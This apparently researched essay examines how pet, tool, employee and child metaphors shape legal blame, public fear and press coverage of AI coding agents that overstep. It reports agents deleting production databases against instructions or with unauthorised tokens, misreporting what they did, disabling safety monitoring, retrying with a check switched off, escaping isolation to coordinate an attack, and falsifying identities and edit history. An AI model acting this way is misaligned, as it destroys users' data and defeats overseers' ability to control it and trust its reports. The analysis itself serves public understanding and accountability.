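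The employee comparison is the strictest of the three for the programmer because the client needn't show that the programmer knew about any earlier trouble. An employer also can't avoid liability by blaming the employee, which conflicts with the attitude of some managers in Wiles and colleagues' experiment, who took less accountability themselves for an AI employee's work.

**Children.** Parents in California are liable for damage their child causes if they knew about a habit that put others at risk, could have controlled the child and didn't take reasonable care. A statute also makes them pay for a child's wilful misconduct, usually up to $25,000, a cap that rises with the cost of living. A court probably wouldn't consider the agent's deletion of the credentials wilful, so the client would have to show careless supervision. A programmer who had read the list of planned deletions and reasonably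 missed the danger might owe nothing. French law is harsher and makes parents liable for damage their minor children cause even if they supervised them well.

In practice a California court would probably start with the programmer's contract with the client, the developer's terms of use and ordinary negligence law. But who gets the blame depends heavily on the metaphor, since three of the four put it on the programmer and only the tool metaphor puts it on the company that built the agent.

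### What officials say about tools

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, described AI agents as tools at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. He promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" for as long as he is chairman, according to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026). Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson called such language an attempt to shield companies from liability. When someone tells a tool to do something and it obeys, Ferguson said, nobody would ask, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?"

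His example fits misuse better than overreach. If a user tells an agent to break into a website and it does, the user is clearly to blame. But when an agent tidying a folder deletes the credentials, nobody told it to. Ferguson answers that when companies have claimed that a system escaped their control, the audit trails have shown it doing what it was told. Brinsa mentions an exception, an agent that deleted the production database of a small software company, PocketOS, in April 2026 despite explicit safety rules. He adds that the agent never exceeded the access that people had given it, which shifts the question of blame from who gave the order to who granted that access.

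The experiments are also in some tension with Ferguson's concern about human-like language. Epstein and colleagues found that such language led people to assign less responsibility to the person using the AI and more to the person who had built it. It might therefore reduce the blame on a company that uses someone else's agent and increase the blame on the developer. In some recent incidents, however, the AI company was both the developer and the user, and the experiment doesn't show how people would assign blame in that case.

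Calling an agent a tool does not automatically make its developer liable either. In 2024, as an FTC commissioner, Ferguson opposed the agency's case against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake customer reviews. By Brinsa's summary, Ferguson holds that a provider is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law. Although Ferguson talks about tools, his view is close to the rule about animals with known dangerous tendencies.

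Brinsa stresses that Ferguson's remarks have no legal force by themselves. But *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that an FTC spokesperson has since confirmed an investigation into several AI companies. Zweifel-Keegan adds that the investigation also covers METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and reportedly looks at incidents in which agents left the closed environments meant to contain them. He thinks Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails will in effect oblige firms to record who authorised each task, with what permissions and within what limits. Such records would make it easier to tell whether an agent had overreached or done what it was told.

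Ferguson doesn't think new laws are needed yet, but others see gaps in the existing ones. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that lawmakers at a Senate hearing on rogue agents on 30 September asked how liability could apply to developers. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified that hacking laws are a poor fit. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer, and when an agent oversteps there may be no person who intended it. CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) describes a wider debate about whether to rely on that act, on the FTC or on new legislation.

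Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If the final text required no proof of a defect or carelessness, developers would be even more exposed than an employer, who pays only when the employee was at fault. The client who lost $20,000 looks like a third party and could presumably claim, but a programmer who lost their own credentials might not be able to, because a user isn't obviously a third party.

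## Which pictures of AI make the public more or less afraid?

Fear affects what people let an agent do in the first place, while blame comes only after it has overstepped. A worried programmer will probably give an agent fewer permissions and read its log more closely, and a worried public may demand laws that restrict everyone's agents. If a comparison makes AI seem less frightening, people could become more tolerant of overreach without considering any particular act.

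### Dread and the unknown

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated from accident statistics that people accept roughly a thousand times more risk from things they choose, such as skiing, than from things imposed on them, such as food preservatives. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues preferred to ask people directly. In a study published in 1978, members of a civic group in Oregon rated the risk of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and power mowers to nuclear power. They also scored each one on nine qualities, such as how new it was, whether people took the risk voluntarily and whether they could control it. Researchers call this the psychometric approach to risk.

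Many of the nine scores rose and fell together, so factor analysis, which replaces overlapping measures with a few underlying ones, reduced them to two. Slovic's later work calls these dread and unknown risk. A hazard scores high on dread if it seems uncontrollable, involuntary and able to kill many people at once, and high on unknown risk if it is new, hard to observe and poorly understood. Nuclear power scored high on both and bicycles on neither. Dread influences people's views more. The more they dread a hazard, the riskier they think it is and the more strictly they want the government to regulate it. When researchers repeated the 1978 study almost 40 years later, Americans ranked the hazards in nearly the same order, and dread had even more influence.

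Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a list that Slovic reviewed, contrasts West Nile virus with air pollution from fine particles. People feared the virus because it was new, uncertain and widely known. They fear the pollution less than scientists think they should because it is chronic and gets little attention. Everyday overreach by AI agents may be more like the pollution, since most of it is minor and goes unnoticed, even while rogue AI makes the news.

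The approach helps explain why people fear some hazards more than others, but it is less good at explaining why some people are more afraid than others. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg pointed out that its strong results come from averaging many people's ratings. For individuals, the usual qualities explain only about a fifth of the variation in perceived risk.

Applied to the four frames, the approach suggests the following. These are predictions, not findings.

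| Frame | What should reduce fear | What should increase it | Predicted fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet | Familiar, small, obeys commands | May bite without warning | Low |
| Tool | Familiar, does nothing until someone uses it | Some tools are dangerous | Lowest |
| Employee | Familiar, bound by rules and a contract | Could take someone's job, hard to watch all day | Moderate |
| Child | Weak, means no harm | Will outgrow its parents' control | Low at first, then rising |

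The predictions also depend on who is asked. Unlike a dog's owner, the neighbours did not choose to live with the dog and do not hold the lead. Likewise, a programmer chooses to run an agent, while a client whose credentials are on the same machine may not know it exists. The pet frame could reassure the programmer without reassuring the client.

### Twelve thousand metaphors

*From tools to thieves* provides the best evidence on how Americans picture AI. Between May 2023 and August 2024, researchers at Stanford University and the coaching company BetterUp asked about 1,000 people a month to complete the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___". After removing answers that ChatGPT might have written, they had 11,790 metaphors.

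To sort the metaphors, the researchers used a language model to turn each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that similar metaphors had similar numbers. A clustering program found 50 groups, covering about 80% of the answers. The researchers merged these by hand into 20 "dominant metaphors" and assigned most of the leftover answers to the nearest one. The table shows the four closest to the frames of pet, tool, employee and child. The last column gives the difference in trust, on a five-point scale, associated with each metaphor after the researchers accounted for age, gender, race, use of AI and how warm, competent and human-like the metaphor was.

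| Metaphor | Rank | Share of answers | Change over the period | Difference in trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 1st | 10% | Not significant | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Assistant or employee | 4th | 8% | Rose | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Child | Joint 10th | 4% | Rose | −0.17 |
| Animal | 16th | 2% | Not significant | Not reported |

Only 210 people compared AI to an animal. Few members of the public seem to think of AI that way unless someone suggests it, though developers may talk about leashes and rewards. Adults under 38 were more likely than older adults to compare AI to an animal or a child.

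Over the period, the metaphors became more human. The researchers measured this by having a language model estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit in place of "AI" better than "it":

human-likeness = log [P("he" or "she") / P("it")]

Calling AI a teacher scores above zero and counts as human-like because "He is a teacher" is a more likely sentence than "It is a teacher". The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34%. The metaphors' average warmth rose by 41%, while their competence fell by 8%.

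People who called AI a thief trusted it much less (−0.60) and were less willing to adopt it. Those who called it a god trusted it slightly more (0.16). People who called it an assistant also trusted it more, but the effect fell to zero once the researchers accounted for warmth and competence. They seem to trust AI because they picture a warm and capable assistant, not because of the word itself.

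People who called AI a child may have trusted it less because they expected it to get things wrong, not because they feared it. The trust score averaged beliefs that AI is accurate, safe and good for most people. The child metaphor made no significant difference to people's willingness to adopt AI. That measure comes closer to what people would permit, since it covered relying on AI's decisions and giving it information to do tasks, but it also covered sharing feelings with AI.

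The metaphors explained little of the variation in trust. Demographics and use of AI accounted for 12% of it, the 20 metaphors added 3 percentage points, and their warmth, competence and human-likeness added another 6. The survey also can't show whether the metaphors affect trust, because people who already trust AI may choose kinder ones. It ended before coding agents were in wide use, so most participants were probably thinking of chatbots.

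One participant who thought of a dog described how you might build trust by teaching it one task until it gets it right "100 times out of 100", and then asking it "more random stuff". Many users probably extend an agent's permissions in a similar way. But an agent that oversteps in 1% of tasks, independently each time, has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 tasks without overreach. A perfect record over 100 tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe to leave alone with something irreplaceable.

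### Worry and permission

Most Americans fear that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a report on a September 2026 poll. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous agents. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans want the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority.

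Those questions about catastrophe and national policy have little to do with a deleted credentials file. A British poll by Censuswide, covered by Cawley (2026) in *Brits still aren't comfortable handing over too much control to AI*, is more relevant because it asked 2,000 adults how much control they would give AI agents. The Ukrainian site InternetUA gives the figures in *84% британців не готові передавати ШІ-агентам значний контроль* (2026). The largest group, 34%, would give agents no control. Another 27% wanted an agent to prepare actions and wait for approval, and 23% would let it do routine tasks but wanted to approve the more important ones, so half in effect wanted permission prompts. Only 19% called AI a threat to humanity, which suggests that many people want a veto over agents without being very afraid of them.

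The psychometric approach predicts that fear will fade as AI becomes familiar, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 49% of Americans use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024 (when the question was worded slightly differently), but that views of AI still tend to be negative. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, half of Americans described themselves as worried about AI, as did 48% of daily users. The share who were angry rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

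In a June 2026 YouGov survey of 1,126 Americans, 52% of people who used AI at least daily would let it negotiate the price of a major purchase without human oversight, compared with 8% of people who never used it. For letting AI choose the news they see, the figures were 47% and 4%. We can't attribute the whole gap to familiarity, because people who are comfortable delegating are more likely to become daily users. But if daily users worry almost as much as everyone else and permit far more, asking people how worried they are is a poor way to find out what they will tolerate. A metaphor might make people less afraid of AI without changing what they permit, or lead them to permit more without reducing their fear.

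### The tiger cub and the police dog

Some animal comparisons are meant to frighten people, and others do so unintentionally. In the metaphor survey, one participant called AI "a tame wolf", cool but potentially dangerous, and another compared it to a loving dog that might suddenly bite.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, told CBS News in April 2025 that humanity is like someone with a "really cute tiger cub" who should worry unless they can be very sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used a vaguer image that October in his essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. As a child, he wrote, he was scared by shapes in the dark that turned out to be a pile of clothes, but with AI, people turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".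 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to shape regulation in its favour. People who agree with Sacks may discount the metaphor.

A puppy and a tiger cub behave quite similarly at eight weeks, but people interpret a scratch on the furniture differently because they expect the animals to grow up differently. Slovic makes a similar point about accidents, which he says can act as signals. A train crash that kills many people may cause little public alarm because people think they understand trains. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody, but it transformed the American nuclear industry because people took it as a sign of worse to come. Similarly, someone who thinks of an AI agent as a puppy can dismiss a deleted file as minor misbehavior, while someone who thinks of it as a tiger cub may see the deletion as an early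 warning.

Hinton's tiger comparison fits AI's growth better than a comparison to a dog does. A dog reaches its full size within a year or two, while AI systems have kept getting more capable and nobody knows where they will stop. The tiger comparison is weaker on control, because a tiger's instincts come from evolution and its owner can't change them. Developers have much more influence over what a model learns, though their control is imperfect.

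The two animals also differ in tameness. Breeders have spent thousands of years selecting dogs that get on with people. A trainer can tame an individual tiger, but it remains a wild animal, so people still fear it even when it obeys. Because people talk about training both animals, a listener who hears that developers "trained" a model can't tell which kind they mean. Clark's creature isn't tame either, though he hopes people can find a way to tame it.

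An animal's size limits how much damage it can do. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is what it can access, which a user who thinks of the agent as a puppy may easily overlook.

Finally, people care who controls the robot. de Visser and colleagues mention that Spot, a dog-like robot made by Boston Dynamics, won praise online for its dancing but disturbed residents when it appeared on New York's streets. The city's police had leased one and named it Digidog. They ended the lease early, in April 2021, after an outcry over its use at a public housing block, and a spokesman for the mayor called the robot "creepy". In 2023, under a new mayor, the city announced that it would buy two.

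Part of the unease may have come from the robot's looks. People seem to prefer robots that are either very like an animal or not much like one, and Spot mixes a dog's gait with a headless metal body. But the dancing robot had the same body. This time the police controlled the robot and the residents had not agreed to have it there, and the psychometric approach predicts that both differences would increase fear. The residents' existing feelings about the police surely mattered too, so the case illustrates that prediction but doesn't test it. Experiments that introduced a robot dog as a puppy put the participant in charge of it, so they can't show how bystanders feel.

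For agents, this suggests that a pet comparison will most reassure the people giving the commands. If a team leader jokes that an agent is on a long leash, colleagues whose files it can reach may not be reassured.

### Do people underrate the dog they know?

If thinking of an agent as a pet makes people careless, people should sometimes be careless with actual pets, and research on dog bites suggests they are. In surveys published in 2016, Christine Arhant and colleagues found that many people looking after young children recognised the risk from an unfamiliar dog but assumed their own was safe. About half left the child and the family dog together unsupervised.

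Studies differ on whether familiar dogs cause most bites. Carri Westgarth and colleagues surveyed almost 700 people in Cheshire, England, for a 2018 paper. About a quarter had been bitten at some point, and 55% of the bites came from a dog the person had never met. Studies of children treated in hospital more often find that the child knew the dog.

Trusting a familiar dog can also be reasonable even if it accounts for most of the danger. Suppose, as an invented example, that an owner spends 3,000 hours a year near their own dog and 30 hours near strangers' dogs, and that an hour with a strange dog is 50 times as risky. Counting an hour with the owner's dog as one unit of risk, the totals are:

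Own dog: 3,000 × 1 = 3,000

Strangers' dogs: 30 × 50 = 1,500

A dog owner is right to think that their own dog is much safer, but it still needs precautions because it accounts for two-thirds of the risk. The same applies to an agent that a programmer uses all day. If it oversteps in one task out of 500 and does 40 tasks a day, the programmer should expect overreach about once every 12 or 13 working days.

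Most dog bites never reach official records. Alan Beck and Barbara Jones surveyed more than 3,200 Pennsylvania schoolchildren for a 1985 paper and found that 15.5% had been bitten in a single year, about 36 times the rate known to the health authorities. Children who had been bitten were no more likely than other children to dislike dogs. In the Cheshire survey, a third of bites needed medical treatment and fewer than one in a hundred led to hospital admission, so hospital records would miss nearly all of them.

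People also tend not to blame the dog. In 2015 Westgarth and Francine Watkins published interviews with eight women who had been bitten. The women had generally not expected it to happen to them, and they often blamed themselves or the dog's owner. With so few interviews, the study shows only that some victims think this way.

In these studies, people allow the animal a lot, supervise it loosely, rarely blame it and seldom report what it did. If users treated agents like family dogs, they would be very tolerant of overreach. But none of the studies shows that affection or familiarity causes this tolerance. People may leave bites unreported because most are minor, just as they don't report minor injuries from kitchen knives.

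There is also good reason not to apply the numbers to software. People know at once when they've been bitten, so a bite goes unreported only when the victim decides not to report it. An agent's overreach can also go unreported because the user never noticed it.

Copies of a model also share its faults, unlike dogs, which differ from one another. In Slovic's terms, a deletion by one agent is a signal that every other agent running the same model might do the same. A user who thinks of each agent as an individual pet is likely to miss that signal.

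## How have people described coding agents that overstepped?

When people describe an agent's overreach, the subject they choose for the sentence suggests who is to blame. "The agent deleted the database", "Replit deleted the database" and "I gave an agent the password to the database" could all describe the same event.

Three incidents left an unusually full record of how people described coding agents that overstepped. They involved Replit's coding agent and Google's Gemini CLI, both in July 2025, and an agent working for the software company PocketOS in April 2026. In each case the user published the agent's words and outsiders then retold the story, so we can compare what the agent did with what people called it. These incidents aren't a representative sample, because people rarely write about a file they simply restored from a backup, and a dramatic apology from an agent helps a story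 spread.

### The agent that "panicked"

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent part of July 2025 trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds software from requests in ordinary language. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted a live database with records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. He had imposed a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes his instruction that there be "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", so the deletion was overreach. The agent then told him that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, wouldn't work, but he tried it and got his data back.

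When Lemkin confronted the agent, it called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and said it had "panicked instead of thinking". When prompted to rate its behaviour, it gave itself 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophe. At Lemkin's request, it also wrote an apology email, which he said contained lies or half-truths.

Lemkin described Replit in different ways. In one post, reproduced by The Stack, he wrote that it "goes rogue during a code freeze". In another, quoted by Fortune, he called it "a tool, with flaws like every tool", then complained that it "ignores all orders". People don't usually give orders to tools, so he was using two frames in one post. He had also nicknamed the agent "Replie", and he told Fortune that all AIs "lie", which he considered as much a feature as a bug.

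Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". He announced that Replit would separate the databases that developers experiment on from the live ones, and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. According to TechTarget, he also said that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". This explanation implies that somebody at Replit failed to provide the documentation, whereas saying that the agent panicked seems to put the fault in its character.

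Most press coverage followed the agent's account. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, collects five news reports, and all five headlines blame the deletion on the AI or on Replit. Two use "goes rogue" and three accuse the AI of lies or "fibs". One combines two frames, describing an "AI coding tool" that "lies to cover its tracks". BGR's *AI 'Vibe Coding' Agent Deleted An Entire Database Because It Panicked* presents the agent's remark as the cause of the deletion. The Stack's title instead describes a "vibe coding" CEO who deletes a production database.

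The catalogue's automatic classifier labelled the incident unintentional and named the AI as its main cause. The entry also lists both Replit and "Replit AI agent" as alleged developers and deployers of the system, which makes the agent one of its own alleged developers.

Readers of Tom's Hardware suggested other things to blame. One asked how an AI can "panic" and whether people shouldn't still call such things bugs. Another wrote "You're fired!" A third asked why the AI had access to a live database at all.

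### "Gross incompetence" with a folder

A few days later, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager experimenting with Gemini CLI, asked it to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked, and the files disappeared.

This wasn't clearly overreach, since Gupta wanted the files moved and the agent botched the job. Yet its apology was the most abject of the three, so how sorry an agent sounds is evidently no guide to how far it exceeded its scope. "I have failed you completely and catastrophically," it wrote, citing its "gross incompetence". On frontpage, a site that mirrors the programmers' forum Hacker News, one reader couldn't help feeling sorry for "poor Gemini".

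Outsiders described the Gemini CLI data loss in milder words than the agent had. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* attributes it to the agent "misinterpreting" a failed command. OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025) groups it with security flaws in the same product and describes the system as having "malfunctioned". That summary comes from the OECD's incident monitor, whose summaries are AI-generated. The same monitor described Replit's agent in more human terms. In OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), the assistant "ignored explicit instructions" and fabricated data "to cover up the error". The contrast is partly fair, because Lemkin had given Replit's agent explicit instructions, while Gupta hadn't forbidden Gemini CLI from doing anything. But "to cover up" attributes a motive that nobody had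 established.

Other engineers described the agents' behavior without attributing motives to them. The software blogger Vanlightly described both incidents as agents making mistakes and then failing to recover from them, and concluded that developers should plan to repair such mistakes as well as prevent them.

On Hacker News, people most often compared coding agents to dangerous equipment. One programmer called them "sharp knives with strange designs", another likened them to a power tool, and a third to rockets that keep exploding until the engineers get them right. In these comparisons, the responsibility falls on the user, and the accompanying advice was to keep backups and run the agent where it can't reach anything valuable. In *Another AI fail*, a discussion on another forum, somebody remarked that "publicly blaming tools is not a good look".

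Gupta responded like a dissatisfied customer, writing that he would happily pay for an AI that doesn't accidentally delete his files. He had Anthropic's Claude in mind, but several readers replied that Claude had deleted their files.

### Nine seconds and two vendors

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. In April 2026 it was using Cursor's coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in its staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When the agent ran into a credential that didn't match, it found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The deletion took about nine seconds. The volume held the live database, and the backups seemed to be lost with it.

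The deletion was overreach because nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. If the agent's later explanation is right, the deletion was also a mistake, because the agent had assumed it would affect only the test system.

The company's founder, Jeremy Crane, described the incident in a post that drew more than 6.8 million views. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026) calls the agent's explanation a "written confession" that listed the safety rules it had broken. Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'* calls it a "blunt confession". The agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying and that it should have asked first.

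Crane blamed "systemic failures across two heavily-marketed vendors", Cursor and Railway, rather than the agent. Slashdot's *AI Agent Designed To Speed Up Company's Coding Wipes Entire Database* quotes him saying that the story wasn't about "one bad agent or one bad API" (an API is the interface through which programs send each other commands), but about a whole industry. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports his complaints in more detail. Railway's API had carried out the deletion without asking anyone to type the volume's name or confirm by text message, and Cursor's own published advice stresses human approval for such operations.

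The confession helped his case because it showed that the agent could recite the safety rules it had just broken. Written rules weren't enough to restrain it, so a company that relied on them should have added a technical barrier. That argument works whether or not the agent understood what it was confessing to.

Railway's founder, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a token that allowed everything had "decided" to call an old part of Railway's system that didn't delay deletions. In one sentence he blamed the AI, the customer who had given it the token, and some of his own company's code. Railway has since added the delay. Freedom of the Press Foundation partly blamed the loss on the decision to give an agent access to the live system, although PocketOS apparently hadn't realised how much the token allowed.

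Railway restored the data about half an hour after Cooper got in touch. Crane and Lemkin criticized the incidents harshly, but neither gave up on agents in general. Crane told ABC News that he was still "extremely bullish" on AI and would use it every day. Lemkin responded to Masad's list of fixes with "Mega improvements - love it!", though Tom's Hardware reported that he wouldn't trust Replit with further projects.

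| Incident | Speaker | Wording | Implied culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | The agent | "Panicked instead of thinking" | The agent |
| Replit | Lemkin | "Goes rogue"; "a tool, with flaws" | The agent; the product |
| Replit | Masad | "Should never be possible" | Replit |
| Gemini CLI | The agent | "Gross incompetence" | The agent |
| Gemini CLI | OECD monitor | "Malfunctioned" | The product |
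| PocketOS | The agent | "I guessed" | The agent |
| PocketOS | Crane | "Systemic failures" | Cursor and Railway |
| PocketOS | Cooper | "Rogue customer AI" | The agent and the customer, with some fault at Railway |

### What is an agent's confession worth?

In all three incidents the agent blamed itself, and journalists quoted it. Its account is weak evidence of why it acted.

A language model answers "Why did you do that?" as it answers anything else, by producing text that fits the conversation so far. The conversation includes the commands the agent ran, so the model can often report correctly *what* happened. It doesn't usually include a record of the processes inside the model that produced those commands. When asked for a motive, the model can write one that a person in the same position might give, and the human writing it learned from includes many people who panicked, guessed or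 let somebody down.

A commenter on Hacker News suggested checking a model by inventing a list of actions, presenting it to the model as its own work, and asking why it did them. In the commenter's experience, the model will explain acts it never performed, for example by saying that it was testing whether the user was paying attention. This is an anecdote, but the check is easy to repeat.

The wording of a question also affects how an agent explains its actions. In his question, Lemkin had already accused the agent of deleting everything without permission during a freeze. Developers train models partly to please users, and a model trained to be agreeable will tend to accept such an accusation.

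The reasoning can be put as a formula. Let C be the claim that something like panic caused the deletion, and let S be the agent's statement that it panicked. Then

odds of C after S = odds of C before S × P(S | C) / P(S | not C)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent accused in this way writes "I panicked" 60% of the time when C is true and 50% of the time when C is false. The statement is then 1.2 times as likely if C is true, so someone who gave C a 10% chance before reading it should now give it about 12%. We could learn much from a confession only if we knew that agents seldom make it when it is false.

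Some of the agents' statements could be checked, and not all of them were accurate. Replit's agent was wrong about the rollback. Gemini's agent wrote that it had sent Gupta's files to "an unknown location", and a reader of *Another AI fail* objected that moving files to a folder that doesn't exist produces an error and deletes nothing. That isn't always true either. If a program moves the files one at a time, the computer may treat the missing folder's name as a new name for each file, so that each file overwrites the one before and only the last still exists.

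An agent's explanation can still be useful as a lead. Another Hacker News commenter pointed out that a session's log is often huge, and that a model can read it and suggest what went wrong much faster than a person can. Anybody with the log can test the PocketOS agent's statement "I didn't verify" by looking for a command that checked what the volume contained, but they can't use the log to test a claim like "I panicked". The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to be skeptical of details that came from the chatbot.

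Anthropic built the same caution into Claude Code's auto mode. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second model that decides whether to block an agent's actions. This model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but the developers remove the agent's justifications so that it will "judge what the agent did, not what the agent said". It got worse at catching overreach when they left in the agent's prose and the output of its commands.

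### Eager, persistent or deliberate?

Developers' documents use calmer words than the press does. Anthropic calls an agent "overeager" when it understands the user's goal and tries to help, but takes initiative beyond what the user would approve. Qu and colleagues used the same term for their tests. Examples from Anthropic's internal log include an agent that deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, and one that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

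Anthropic distinguishes overeager behaviour from honest mistakes, in which the agent misjudges what an action will affect. Its two other categories are attacks by outsiders and models pursuing their own goals, though Anthropic wrote that it wasn't currently seeing the latter in practice. Under this scheme, the Gemini case was an honest mistake, and the PocketOS case involved both overeagerness and an honest mistake. Replit's agent is harder to classify because the only account of what it was trying to do came from the agent itself.

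"Overeager" is a kind word that people also use for interns and puppies, and it presents the fault as too much of a good quality. But an agent's eagerness to help doesn't reduce the harm to a user who has lost the only copy of a file. Anthropic gave its checking model a much stricter rule than the word implies. Anything the agent chooses to do on its own initiative is unauthorised until the user approves it, and "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them.

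METR, the non-profit evaluator, uses harsher language. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents "deliberately acted against their users' intentions", and scores each on overreach and deception. Twenty-five involved both. METR left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, but it picked the most interesting cases of cheating from its own evaluations, so 25 of 44 can't be read as a general rate.

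Twenty-one of the 44 come from Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models, so the two organisations are partly describing the same behaviour. Both "deliberately" and "overeager" could be accurate. An employee who knowingly breaks a rule to finish a job on time has acted deliberately and has also been overeager. "Deliberately" implies that the agent registered the limit, while "overeager" suggests why it crossed it. How alarming the incident sounds depends partly on which word a reader sees.

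In October 2026, OpenAI used a word much like Anthropic's after finding that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while doing routine work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation".

Persistence, like eagerness, is a virtue until there is too much of it. "Benign" is more reassuring. It can only describe the agents' aims, because weakening a safety monitor isn't benign in its effects, and OpenAI said it couldn't explain those aims. The company properly hedged with "could be", and leaving out the admission would have been easier. But readers are likely to remember "benign" better than the hedge. "Unexplained" would have been less comforting and closer to what OpenAI knew.

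### The argument over "rogue"

By September 2026 AI companies had disclosed several incidents in which agents broke into other organisations' systems, and many headlines used the word "rogue". Several writers objected to it. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, argues that the word implies an independent decision to do something forbidden, whereas what OpenAI's agents did was unexpected but not restricted. He says OpenAI could have ruled out hacking and didn't, so calling the agents rogue gives the company a way to avoid blame. He makes the same complaint about OpenAI's statement that "AI agents in our research environment" had sent data to outside services "when they shouldn't have", which makes the agents the subject and doesn't mention the people who ran the environment.

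Brinsa objects that such language turns a program into a disobedient employee who has "slipped out through a side door". Samsonov (2026), in *Assigning agency to AI means surrendering your own*, insists that Claude is a product, not a colleague, and thinks its human name has helped make it popular. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* (2026) advises reporters on how to avoid making machines sound more human than they are.

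The critics are most persuasive about remedies. Replit's agent broke a clear instruction, and the company responded by separating the databases so that no agent could do the same again. Railway added a delay to deletions. Both changes concern access, and a reader who thinks of the agent as rebellious may never ask who gave it that access. People who think the problem is disobedience may just rewrite the instruction in capital letters, as Lemkin had already done.

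Yet Higgins's definition fits some cases better than he allows. He was writing about OpenAI's agents, but Lemkin had forbidden changes and PocketOS's agent had safety rules, so both agents did something prohibited. It is harder to say whether they "decided" to. The opposite label, obedience, is also hard to apply. In *Rogue AI isn't rebellion. It's obedience*, Trent (2026) writes that an AI in these incidents is doing exactly what people told it to do, or what they allowed it to do, but allowing an action is different from ordering it. Replit's agent was able to delete the database, but Lemkin had told it not to, so "obedience" describes its behavior poorly.

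The argument for a stronger word is that neutral ones can hide unexpected behaviour. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism, but it lists events that "malfunction" would describe badly. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent invented several identities to persuade a real programmer to accept malicious code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. In another incident, METR found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had worked out how to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them cooperated in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

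An investigator who hears that an agent malfunctioned will look for a broken part, while one who hears that it was pursuing a goal will also ask what it tried when its first approach was blocked, and whether it altered the evidence. The second line of questioning can be better even for minor overreach. In one case from Anthropic's log, an agent failed a safety check before releasing some software, then retried with the check switched off. The retry is hard to predict without thinking of the agent as trying to get something done, whatever one believes about its inner life.

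Most critics of the word "rogue" accept that the danger is real. In *Rogue AI*, Furze (2026) writes that none of the recent incidents involved a rogue AI and that this is "exactly why it should worry you". Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, write that the systems still pose risks. Critics also find it hard to avoid the language they dislike. Mapping Ignorance's *The 'WarGames' problem* (2026) argues that agents don't go rogue, but its summary says that they have been on "a hacking spree".

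It's unclear whether calling an agent "rogue" excuses companies. In Epstein and colleagues' experiment, human-like language shifted responsibility *towards* the system's creator. Replit's chief executive apologised amid headlines about a rogue agent, and Crane used a "confession" to accuse two companies. But Cooper's phrase "rogue customer AI" directed blame away from Railway, even though he admitted a fault in its system. The effect probably depends on who is speaking and what else they admit, and the word can't settle who is legally responsible.

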